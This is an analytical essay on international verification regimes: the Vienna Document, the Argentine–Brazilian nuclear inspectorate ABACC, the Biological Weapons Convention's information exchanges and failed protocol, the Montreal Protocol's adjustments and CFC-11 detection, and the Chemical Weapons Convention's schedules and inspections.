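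Some inspections had already stopped before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* reports that from 2020 many countries declined to host inspectors because of the pandemic, though they continued to exchange data. Russia gave the same reason when it suspended inspections in January 2022, the month before the invasion, and it did not resume them. The pandemic was a convenient excuse because other governments had cited it honestly, so Russia's refusal was a much weaker warning than Stockholm's drafters would have hoped.

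### What remained in 2025 and 2026

Russia and Ukraine have both left the yearly data exchange, and most NATO members refuse to hold inspections in Russia or Belarus while the war continues. No state has used the procedure for questioning unusual military activity since March 2022. Among the other participating states, much of the regime still works. In a December 2025 letter printed in the OSCE's *Thirty-Second Meeting of the Ministerial Council* (2025), the Forum's chair wrote that the exchange of military information remained "at a high rate", but added that some countries shared nothing or did not share with everyone. Germany reports that inspections and visits continue, some under bilateral arrangements. The document now mainly provides openness between governments that have little fear of one another.

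In June 2026 the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed modernising the organisation's military instruments, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026). Part of the plan would replace the exchange of historical data with a continuously updated picture that all sides share. On 4 December Russia and Belarus told the OSCE's ministers that conditions were not right for discussing an update of conventional arms control, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *OSCE : la Russie et la Biélorussie dénoncent la militarisation de l'Europe* (2026).

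The Vienna Document has never had its own inspectors. Countries send their own officers to inspect each other's armies, so inspections between two countries stop when their relations break down. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Strengthening the role of the OSCE in times of increased tensions* notes that such measures seem to fail when countries most need them. It suggests giving the OSCE a stronger role in verification, based on the experience of the IAEA and the body that inspects for chemical weapons. Neutral inspectors would be harder to dismiss as an enemy's spies, but they would still need the host's consent. The Russian envoy Yulia Zhdanova called such a role "absolutely unacceptable", citing the OSCE's 2014–2022 monitoring mission in Ukraine, according to *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

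### Argentina and Brazil before inspections

Argentina and Brazil were long-standing rivals, and each had a nuclear programme with parts that no outsider could inspect. Both had rejected the NPT as discriminatory. They accepted item-specific IAEA safeguards on imported reactors, but these did not cover the enrichment plants each was building with its own technology.

In 1983 Argentina's military government announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The plant was outside international safeguards, and many people abroad took the announcement as evidence that Argentina wanted a bomb, according to the Wilson Center. A Brazilian Air Force plane flew over the plant twice. An overflight could confirm that the buildings existed but could hardly show how far the uranium inside was enriched.

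Argentina and Brazil had signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in 1980, while both were under military rule. They began to address sensitive nuclear plants after civilians took power, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney met for the first time in November 1985, at Foz do Iguaçu on the border. Argentina proposed a system of mutual safeguards. Brazil was hesitant, so the presidents settled for declaring that both programmes were peaceful and setting up a joint working group of officials.

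### From presidential visits to a joint inspectorate

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Argentina showed a Brazilian delegation the Pilcaniyeu plant in 1987. The next year, Brazil received an Argentine delegation at Aramar, where the Brazilian navy was developing centrifuges to enrich uranium. Each visit came with another presidential declaration.

The visitors could see the size of a plant, judge its technology and meet the people who ran it, but they did not audit its uranium and saw only what their hosts chose to show them. When the Argentines toured Aramar, Brazil still had a shaft at Serra do Cachimbo, an air force site in the Amazon, that its military had intended for a nuclear test. The visits had not exposed or ended that project. In September 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, went to the site and threw a spadeful of lime into the shaft to show that the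 programme was over.

That November, Collor and President Carlos Menem of Argentina agreed on a common nuclear policy. Their declaration approved a Common System of Accounting and Control, under which both countries would keep the same kind of records on their nuclear material. It also began reciprocal inspections and opened talks with the IAEA, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International.

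On 18 July 1991 the two governments signed an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico. They promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and not to test, make or acquire any nuclear explosive device, which ruled out even a "peaceful" explosion like India's. The agreement also created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the common accounting system. Both congresses approved the agreement, and it came into force that December.

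ABACC is based in Rio de Janeiro. Its inspectors come from the nuclear organisations of Argentina and Brazil, and each country's inspectors check the other's plants. They use much the same accounting methods as the IAEA, so only the choice of inspectors was new.

### Why neighbours could inspect what outsiders could not

The IAEA was technically able to check both countries' enrichment plants, but neither country would accept full inspection under the NPT, which they regarded as a system designed by the nuclear powers for everyone else. A bilateral arrangement avoided that objection because Brazil and Argentina made the same concessions. Both governments could present it at home as an agreement between equals.

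It also addressed each country's main worry. Brazil wanted to know what was happening at Pilcaniyeu, and its own engineers could now go and look. An IAEA statement that Argentina's imported reactors were in order would have reassured Brazil much less. The visitors also understood the technology and its difficulties, since their own country was trying to build something similar.

A sceptic could object that two countries might go easy on each other if both wanted to keep the option of a weapon. Neither would gain much by exposing the other, and mutual inspection would make their nuclear programmes look peaceful. ABACC's own reports could not fully dispel this suspicion in Washington or Santiago.

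On 13 December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a second agreement, the Quadripartite Agreement, which applies the equivalent of comprehensive safeguards to all nuclear material in both countries. The two countries had refused outside inspection of their whole programmes for two decades, but accepted it within months of agreeing to inspect each other. The IAEA coordinates its work with ABACC but draws its own conclusions. The agreement came into force in 1994, when both countries also fully joined the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the Latin American ban on nuclear weapons. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and the IAEA accepted the existing agreement as meeting the NPT's safeguards requirement.

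### Why neither has accepted the Additional Protocol

Neither country has accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which requires wider declarations and gives inspectors access to more places. Brazil's main objection is political. In its 2008 national defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the treaty's five nuclear-armed states had made progress on disarmament. In this view, Brazil has already renounced nuclear weapons in its constitution and opened its plants to two inspectorates, while those five states have kept their arsenals.

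Brazil also has secrets to protect. Its navy developed the centrifuges that the country uses to make fuel and is working on a reactor for a submarine. The protocol would require Brazil to declare its manufacture of centrifuge parts, and inspectors could ask to visit the workshops. Brazil objected to exposing its private suppliers when the protocol was being negotiated. Managed access would protect some of this information, though probably not enough to satisfy the navy.

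Argentina seems to have fewer objections than Brazil, but the joint system depends on equal obligations, and signing without Brazil would upset that balance. The two governments have also presented ABACC as an additional assurance that few other countries provide. In 2011 the main nuclear exporters partly accepted this argument. They agreed that, for the time being, a country buying enrichment or reprocessing technology could belong to such a regional system in place of the protocol, which removed one of the stronger incentives to sign.

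The argument that ABACC can substitute for the Additional Protocol is technically weak, because a second group of inspectors makes it harder to divert declared material, while the protocol is meant to help find undeclared activities. But Argentina and Brazil had built ABACC to reassure each other, and once it did, they had little need of their own to expand it.

### What early measures contributed and what new leaders changed

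The early measures made inspections possible but not likely, and in both regions inspections came fairly soon after a change of leadership. The Soviet Union had not agreed to admit inspectors during eleven years of voluntary notices, but did so about eighteen months after Gorbachev took office. Brazil declined Argentina's proposal for mutual safeguards in 1985, but a new president accepted them five years later.

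Confidence-building measures saved time once leaders wanted an agreement. Gorbachev's negotiators had a conference already in session, with draft measures under discussion and a mandate that called for verification. In South America, the 1985 working group had become a standing committee, and Argentina and Brazil praised its work in their 1990 declaration. Officials had already toured each other's most sensitive plants, so they could design an accounting system for them without first finding out what was there. These contacts probably explain why the two countries agreed on the common system in months rather than years.

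Inspections did not always need baseline data to begin. Europe had inspections in 1986 but no full exchange of data on forces until 1990, so inspectors at first had little more to go on than notices of exercises. They could still do useful work, such as counting tanks in a field. Argentina and Brazil drew up common accounts before regular inspections began, because a nuclear inspector cannot tell whether anything is missing without an opening inventory.

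The two systems differ most in how easily a new leader can undo them. Russia left the Vienna Document's inspections without breaking a treaty, and there was no permanent inspectorate to continue them. ABACC's inspections might also stop if relations between Argentina and Brazil broke down, which hasn't happened yet. But a government that wanted to expel all inspectors would also have to break its agreement with the IAEA and answer to the agency's Board.

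## Biological weapons: information exchange that never became verification

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire weapons that use germs or toxins, and to destroy any they have. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective use. An inspector who found anthrax would therefore still have to work out what it was for.

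Unlike the later treaty on chemical weapons, the BWC has no inspectorate. A BWC member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022, Russia became the first member to use the complaint procedure, over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Its proposal for an investigation won two of the Council's fifteen votes.

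### The annual forms

BWC members hold a review conference about every five years. At the second, in 1986, they agreed to exchange information each year to reduce "doubts and suspicions". A background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), the small UN office that serves the treaty, recounts that the exchange covered four areas at first and eight from 1991, before a revision in 2011 produced the present forms. By 15 April each year, governments should report on:

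- research centres, laboratories and programmes for defence against biological weapons;
- outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins;
- their efforts to encourage the publication and use of research;
- laws and regulations;
- past offensive and defensive programmes;
- plants that make vaccines.

The 1991 additions considerably widened what the regime covered by adding biodefence and past weapons programmes, but they did not make it more intrusive, because nobody gained the right to check a state's return.

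Members disagree about what it means for the forms to be politically binding. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, some governments treat submitting the forms as entirely voluntary, while others argue that the commitment includes some obligation to take part. Several governments wanted to settle the question by making submission compulsory.

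Participation has risen slowly. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports 106 returns in 2023, the first year above 100, and a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, the support unit had received 108 returns for that year, from about 57% of the 189 members. Bhutan told other members that small states mainly lack the resources to fill in the forms, not the political will. That is plausible, because a health ministry with few staff must collect information from several other departments and gets little benefit from doing so.

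Even a full set of returns would not show whether governments were complying, because the forms aren't detailed enough. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also points to restricted access to many returns, a lack of analysis and doubts about their accuracy.

### What the Soviet Union left out

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the BWC and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

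From 1987 the Soviet Union took part in the annual exchange without disclosing its weapons programme. Other governments could not expose the omission using the forms. They learned far more from Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991 British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites with the Soviet government's agreement. They saw equipment for testing germs as aerosols, and work on a scale that vaccines could hardly explain. Their hosts denied that the programme was offensive, but the visitors left convinced that it was.

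In 1992 Russia's new government used the new form on past programmes to admit to offensive work from 1946 until March 1992. But it played down production and denied that the country had stockpiled weapons, and the American and British governments considered its account incomplete and misleading. That September the three governments agreed to visit one another's sites. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits lapsed within a few years.

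### From expert study to draft protocol

The 1991 review conference also set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. They assessed 21 measures, from monitoring scientific publications to inspecting sites, against six criteria. According to FAS (1993), they concluded that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees" in increasing confidence, but that governments could not rely on any single one.

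Nuclear inspectors depend on accounting for material, but this does not work for bacteria because they can multiply quickly. With enough nutrients, a vial of one million bacteria that double every 30 minutes could grow to about a trillion in ten hours, so measuring the stock in the morning would not show how much the laboratory could have by evening. VEREX therefore looked at combinations of measures, such as a declaration followed by a visit to see whether the equipment and staff fitted the declared work.

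In 1994 a special conference created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, which began work in 1995. Its mandate was to draft proposals that could include verification measures and a "legally binding instrument" (Dando and Whitby, 2025). In March 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a complete compromise draft. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have routinely visited some declared sites, helped clarify doubtful declarations, and investigated suspected violations.

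### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the draft "even with changes", the Arms Control Association reported. *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the United States also rejected further negotiations on the same lines.

*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) mainly objected that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. USINFO (2001), a US government information service, reported a further worry about the international arrangements through which supplier countries coordinate export controls, because some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen those controls.

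The point about detection was strong, because a government that hid a weapons laboratory would not declare it, and routine visits would go to honest sites. A cheat at a declared site could clean the equipment or claim to be making a vaccine. Visits might also expose a drug company's valuable production strain, or reveal which germs a country's biodefence laboratory could not yet defend against. The risk to biodefence was real for the United States. In September 2001 it emerged that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet bomblet and a small germ plant made from commercial parts, to study the threat. The United States had not listed these projects in its annual forms.

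Supporters of the protocol thought the Americans were applying the wrong test. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, had appeared with Mahley before a congressional subcommittee two weeks earlier. The introduction to Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, quotes Leonard's view that completing the protocol would enhance American security despite its "clear imperfections". Supporters argued that a cheat would run risks he didn't run under the existing treaty, because he would have to keep a false declaration consistent for years and explain it to visitors. They also argued that managed access could protect trade secrets, and complained that American negotiators had themselves made the draft weaker at detection by pressing for narrower declarations and lighter visits.

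The two American objections are compatible, since a visit can expose an honest company's secrets and still miss a hidden weapon. But together they left the negotiators little room, because stricter visits would have put more secrets at risk and gentler ones would have been more likely to miss a weapon. Leonard's side had the better case on what to compare the protocol with, because the alternative in 2001 was a set of unchecked forms, which detected less than the draft would have. The Americans could have asked for better protection of secrets, but they refused any amended text and so never found out whether the others would agree to it.

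The Ad Hoc Group broke up on 18 August after more than six years of talks, unable to agree even on its final report (Rissanen, 2001, *A Turning Point to Nowhere*). At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the other members suspended the meeting for a year to avoid a complete collapse. Nobody has formally ended the mandate.

### The working group set up in 2022

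For two decades after that, members discussed science, national laws and assistance, but did not negotiate on verification. The December 2022 review conference put the subject back on the agenda by creating a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group covers seven topics, including verification and the forms, and decides by consensus. Members asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

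It missed that date. In late 2024 Russia halted a plan for a special conference to adopt two less contentious parts of the package, a body to review scientific developments and another to support cooperation in peaceful biology. When the group closed its session in December 2025, it had agreed on about half of its draft report, according to CBW Events (2025). The annual meeting of members the following week could not adopt a programme of work and dealt only with procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia's position (CBW Events, 2025).

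Negotiations sped up in 2026. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text, according to the support unit's count, reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The percentage is a poor guide to how close they are to a final agreement, because the disputed passages concern who can block later decisions and whether exporters may refuse to sell equipment, and because governments have agreed each paragraph on condition that they agree the whole. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, though the United States also held up several passages in August.

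Five working days remain to reach an agreement, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The next review conference, in 2027, would have to approve any agreement.

Even if adopted, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would not itself create inspections. Under the draft, another group would develop verification measures, possibly including compulsory declarations and on-site checks. That group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, or to an earlier special conference. The draft would also have members review the forms every five years and would enlarge the support unit from four people to seven.

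In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system (Fluegel, 2025). The United States had opposed verification for more than two decades, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025). During the August 2026 session, the United States and Germany held a side event on AI tools, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In the negotiations that week, however, the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the verification text. Software may help analysts compare returns with published research or trade records, but somebody still needs the authority to follow up on the findings.

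### Why the exchange did not grow

The most visible difference from nuclear safeguards is the lack of an institution. BWC members created the support unit only in 2006, to organise meetings and collect forms, and it cannot question what governments submit. When Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA had a secretariat to draft proposals and a Board to approve some of them within months. Russia's admission in 1992 was a comparable shock, but the BWC had no such bodies, and its members took until 2001 to produce a full draft protocol. By then the goodwill of the early 1990s had faded. A standing institution might have secured something sooner, but it could not have made the United States accept the protocol. The support unit is also small because the governments that pay for it chose to keep it small.

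The treaty also has no clause that lets a governing body tighten the rules by vote. It can be amended, but an amendment takes effect only once a majority of members accept it, and then binds only those that have accepted it. The protocol's supporters could also have adopted a treaty among themselves in 2001, but they chose not to go ahead without the country that had the largest biotechnology industry. The consensus rule has mattered more than the missing clause because it lets one government stop even a modest step, as Russia did in 2024. Members did extend the forms under the same rule in 1991, so it prevents expansion only when a government chooses to object.

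Dual-use laboratories better explain the absence of strong verification, though the difficulty they pose is easy to overstate. The visitors to Biopreparat in 1991 recognised a weapons programme from its equipment and scale. In Iraq, UN inspectors traced imports of tens of tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than the country's hospitals needed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological weapons. Those inspectors had exceptional powers because Iraq had lost a war, so their success does not show that routine visits would work equally well. Dual-use technology also cannot explain why members have never made even the forms compulsory, since laboratories would not have to admit visitors.

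The evidence best supports the explanation that a few powerful governments have opposed verification. The consensus rule gives them a veto, and the dual-use problem gives them defensible reasons to use it. "Lack of political will" is too vague a description, since many members wanted more in 2001 and most now support the direction of the working group's draft. The United States was also not the only obstacle in 2001. Frederico Meyer, who now chairs the working group and was a Brazilian delegate in the last stages of the protocol talks, recalled that members were still far apart on many fundamental issues. American support might therefore not have been enough to save the protocol, but the other members stopped trying without it.

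## Ozone and chemical weapons: treaties that widen by vote or by timetable

Under the biological convention, one government can block even a modest change. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties include ways around this problem. Members of the ozone treaty can tighten its limits by a vote that also binds countries that voted against the change. The chemical weapons treaty set a start date for a new class of factory inspections, which began on time because members did not vote to stop them.

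### Research first, then cuts

In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Governments opened negotiations in 1981, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), and adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985.

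The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985) requires members to cooperate on research, observe the ozone layer systematically and share their data. It doesn't limit any chemical, but members promised to control activities "should it be found" that these were damaging the ozone layer. They could also adopt protocols with stricter rules at any meeting, given six months' notice of the text.

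Two months after the Vienna Convention was adopted, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They had been taking measurements there since the 1950s, so the discovery did not result from the treaty's monitoring. The convention's contribution was mainly diplomatic. Governments had agreed at Vienna to keep negotiating about CFCs, and they completed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

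The protocol came into force in January 1989. Its original limits, listed in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. The cut to 50% would take effect unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Developing countries had extra time to comply.

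Each member must also report its production, imports and exports every year. The protocol calculates consumption from these figures:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 194 of the ozone treaty's 198 members had submitted their 2024 data by 31 October 2025, and that the other four were formally in breach. A much smaller share of the biological convention's members return its yearly forms. Ozone reports are compulsory, and poorer countries get money to help them comply.

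### Tightening a limit by vote

Members can change the cuts for a chemical already on the protocol's lists through an "adjustment". The current rules are in Article 2(9), as published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat:

1. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all members at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
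3. Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The UN, which keeps the treaty's official records, notifies every member. Six months later the change binds all of them, including any that voted against it, unless the decision sets another date.

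Suppose 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote on a faster phase-out, which needs 100 votes to pass. If 95 developing and 15 developed countries support it, it gets 110 votes but fails because most developed countries opposed it. The 1987 rule instead required the winning side to account for at least half of total consumption, which gave the largest users most of the power. Members replaced that rule in 1990, when they were trying to persuade large developing countries to join.

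Members have adopted every adjustment so far by consensus. The voting rule probably still matters, because a government that expects to lose a vote has more reason to negotiate than one with a veto.

The first adjustments, agreed in London on 29 June 1990, came into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They turned the planned 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and members later moved the deadline up to 1996 for developed countries.

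A later adjustment dealt with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced many CFCs and do less damage to ozone. Under the old schedule, developing countries could keep using HCFCs at 2015 levels until 2040. At a meeting in Montreal from 17 to 21 September 2007, members agreed to a faster phase-out. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* froze these countries' use in 2013 at the average of 2009 and 2010 levels, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Montreal Adjustment* lists the cuts that followed. A country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes could use 900 tonnes in 2015, 650 in 2020 and 325 in 2025. From 2030 to 2040 it may use an average of 25 tonnes a year, and only to service existing equipment.

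The new schedule bound every member from 14 May 2008, less than eight months after the meeting (IISD (2008)). The IISD, a research institute, linked the decision to rising HCFC production in developing countries, which a carbon-credit scheme under the UN climate treaty had unintentionally encouraged. Members could correct this side effect of another agreement without waiting for nearly 200 governments to ratify the change.

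### Adding a new gas: the Kigali Amendment

Adding a chemical to the protocol requires an amendment rather than an adjustment. Two-thirds of those voting can adopt an amendment, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. A government therefore knows when it joins which of its industries other members can vote to restrict further.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another replacement for CFCs, do not harm ozone, but many warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing them under the protocol, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026), and members adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. It reached the 20 ratifications it needed in November 2017 (IIR's *Kigali Amendment*) and came into force on 1 January 2019. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 members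 had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The other 22 are not bound by its limits.

The amendment took almost ten years to go from proposal to force, but little of that time was spent waiting for ratifications. Governments took the first seven years to reach agreement, partly because India, China and others argued that HFCs, which do not harm ozone, belonged under the climate treaty. The amendment then had enough ratifications more than a year before its scheduled start date. The need to ratify mostly affected how many countries were bound, and many that ratified late had no urgent duties to avoid by waiting. India ratified in 2021, but its HFC freeze begins only in 2028 and its first cut, of 10%, in 2032.

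Once a country has ratified the amendment, other members can help tighten its HFC limits by adjustment.

### The CFC-11 that nobody had declared

Countries report their own figures under the Montreal Protocol, which has no international inspectors. But CFCs stay in the air for decades and spread around the world, so scientists can compare the reports with atmospheric measurements.

CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in insulating foam, has an average lifetime of about 57.5 years in the atmosphere. If the atmosphere holds 5.2 million tonnes, about 90,000 tonnes should break down in a year. If the total falls by only 23,000 tonnes, new emissions must have added about 67,000 tonnes.

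Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used the same reasoning with detailed measurements and models. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, but the decline in CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. Using a simple model, they estimated emissions in 2014–2016 at 67,000 tonnes a year, 13,000 more than the average for 2002–2012. They warned that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the increase.

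Circulation couldn't explain everything, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation, because the share of the stored gas that escaped each year would have had to double in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

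Journalists and environmental campaigners then traced its use to foam manufacturers in China. According to idw, a German science news service, the Chinese authorities confirmed that factory inspections had found banned substances, though far less than the measurements implied. They also described arrests, seizures and the demolition of plants, idw reports. By 2019 annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes, according to NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021). Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the drop from the 2014–2017 average, give or take 30 percentage points.

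Measurement revealed a violation that was missing from declarations, but only after more than five years. It could not identify a factory, so the Chinese government had to identify factories itself. According to NOAA, gaps in the monitoring network prevented scientists from locating the remaining sources.

Members have struggled to close those gaps. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making one of the HCFCs, exceed the reported and estimated amounts by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year. In November 2025 one delegation wanted the expert panels to look specifically at eastern China, but members removed the reference to the region after others objected, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. They approved $100,000 to continue evaluating possible monitoring sites and prepare for the next steps. The discrepancy was still a concern when they met in Kigali a year later, according to KT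 Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

### Chemical weapons: changing the lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Its 193 members promise never to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked the destruction of declared stockpiles, which the United States completed in July 2023. They also inspect factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses.

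The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on one of the treaty's three lists, called schedules. The schedules determine which chemicals members must declare and how closely inspectors check them.

Amending the main text is very difficult. More than half of all members must vote in favour, none may vote against, and every member that voted in favour must then ratify. Article XV provides an easier route for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, including any change to the schedules:

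1. A member proposes a change, and the OPCW's director-general evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, made up of 41 members, makes a recommendation within another 90 days.
3. If the Council recommends the change, it passes automatically unless a member objects within 90 days.
4. If a member objects, the decision goes to the next annual conference of all members, which can approve the change by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails.
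5. An approved change binds every member, normally after 180 days.

A single objection can therefore delay a change but not block it. Members first used this route in 1999, when they relaxed a rule so that laboratories shipping tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical tests no longer had to give 30 days' notice.

The first additions to the schedules followed an attack in Salisbury, England. In March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Using the agent as a weapon was already illegal, but Novichoks were not on the schedules, so a laboratory could make small amounts for defensive research without declaring them.

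The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of Novichoks in October 2018, and the Council recommended the change in January 2019. Russia objected within the 90 days allowed. It had proposed its own list, which the Council did not support at first. After Russia revised its list, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. They took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal. Members must now declare any production of the listed Novichoks. These chemicals also count towards the one-tonne limit on the total amount of the most dangerous scheduled chemicals that a country may hold for permitted purposes such as research.

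### Inspections that began on schedule

Thousands of factories have equipment that could produce a chemical weapon, though the chemicals they make are not on any schedule. Members must declare sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of most organic chemicals, and plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are found in many chemical weapons. Negotiators disagreed over whether inspectors needed to visit these factories, and compromised by delaying the start of inspections.

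Inspections would begin in the fourth year unless members blocked them in the third, after the director-general had reported on how the other industrial inspections had gone. The conference met in the summer of 1999 and did not change the date, so inspections began in 2000.

Stopping them would have required consensus or a two-thirds vote. If the treaty had instead required a vote to start them, opponents could have blocked them with a little over a third of the votes. By 1999 members could also see how inspectors behaved in factories, which made the decision less risky than it would have been in 1993.

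The treaty still limits these visits. Inspectors give at least five days' notice and normally stay for no more than 24 hours. Each country's yearly limit is three inspections plus 5% of its number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. This limit also covers inspections of plants that make the least sensitive scheduled chemicals. A country with 100 sites can receive eight inspections and one with 1,000 can receive 20, so the largest industries get proportionally the least scrutiny. Even so, in the years before the pandemic these plants accounted for about 170 of the OPCW's 241 industrial inspections a year.

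### Challenge inspections that nobody has requested

On paper, the challenge inspection is the convention's strongest power. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The Executive Council can block a request within 12 hours if three-quarters of all its members vote that it is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. The suspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours, but it can use managed access to protect secrets.

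No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the convention, and Britain asked the OPCW to test samples from Salisbury but did not ask it to search a Russian laboratory. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok in 2020, 45 countries sent Russia formal questions under the convention, and Russia answered with questions of its own.

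A government that requests an inspection makes a serious public accusation and may have to reveal secret intelligence. The accused government could have five days between the first notice and the inspectors' entry, perhaps long enough to remove a small quantity of chemicals or clean a laboratory. If inspectors then find nothing, the accused government can claim that they have cleared it. It can also retaliate with a request of its own. The United States further weakened these inspections in 1998, when Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse them on national security grounds.

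Supporters argue that challenge inspections deter cheating even if nobody uses them. They may, but potential cheats have seen governments pass up the option for almost thirty years, including after the use of nerve agents. The first request will seem more extraordinary the longer governments wait.

Members have been more willing to give the OPCW new tasks by vote. In June 2018, after repeated chemical attacks in Syria, they voted 82 to 24 to let it identify who was responsible. Russia objected that the convention gave the OPCW no such power, but could not block the decision.

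### Why governments accepted these clauses

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who led the UN Environment Programme during the ozone talks, called Montreal a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*. The first limits were modest, and governments added further limits as they gained experience. Many agreements that start this way never grow, but governments could accept binding votes on ozone partly because complying was becoming cheaper. A few large companies made most CFCs, and several expected to sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest, said in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, so a manufacturer could not easily escape the rules by moving.

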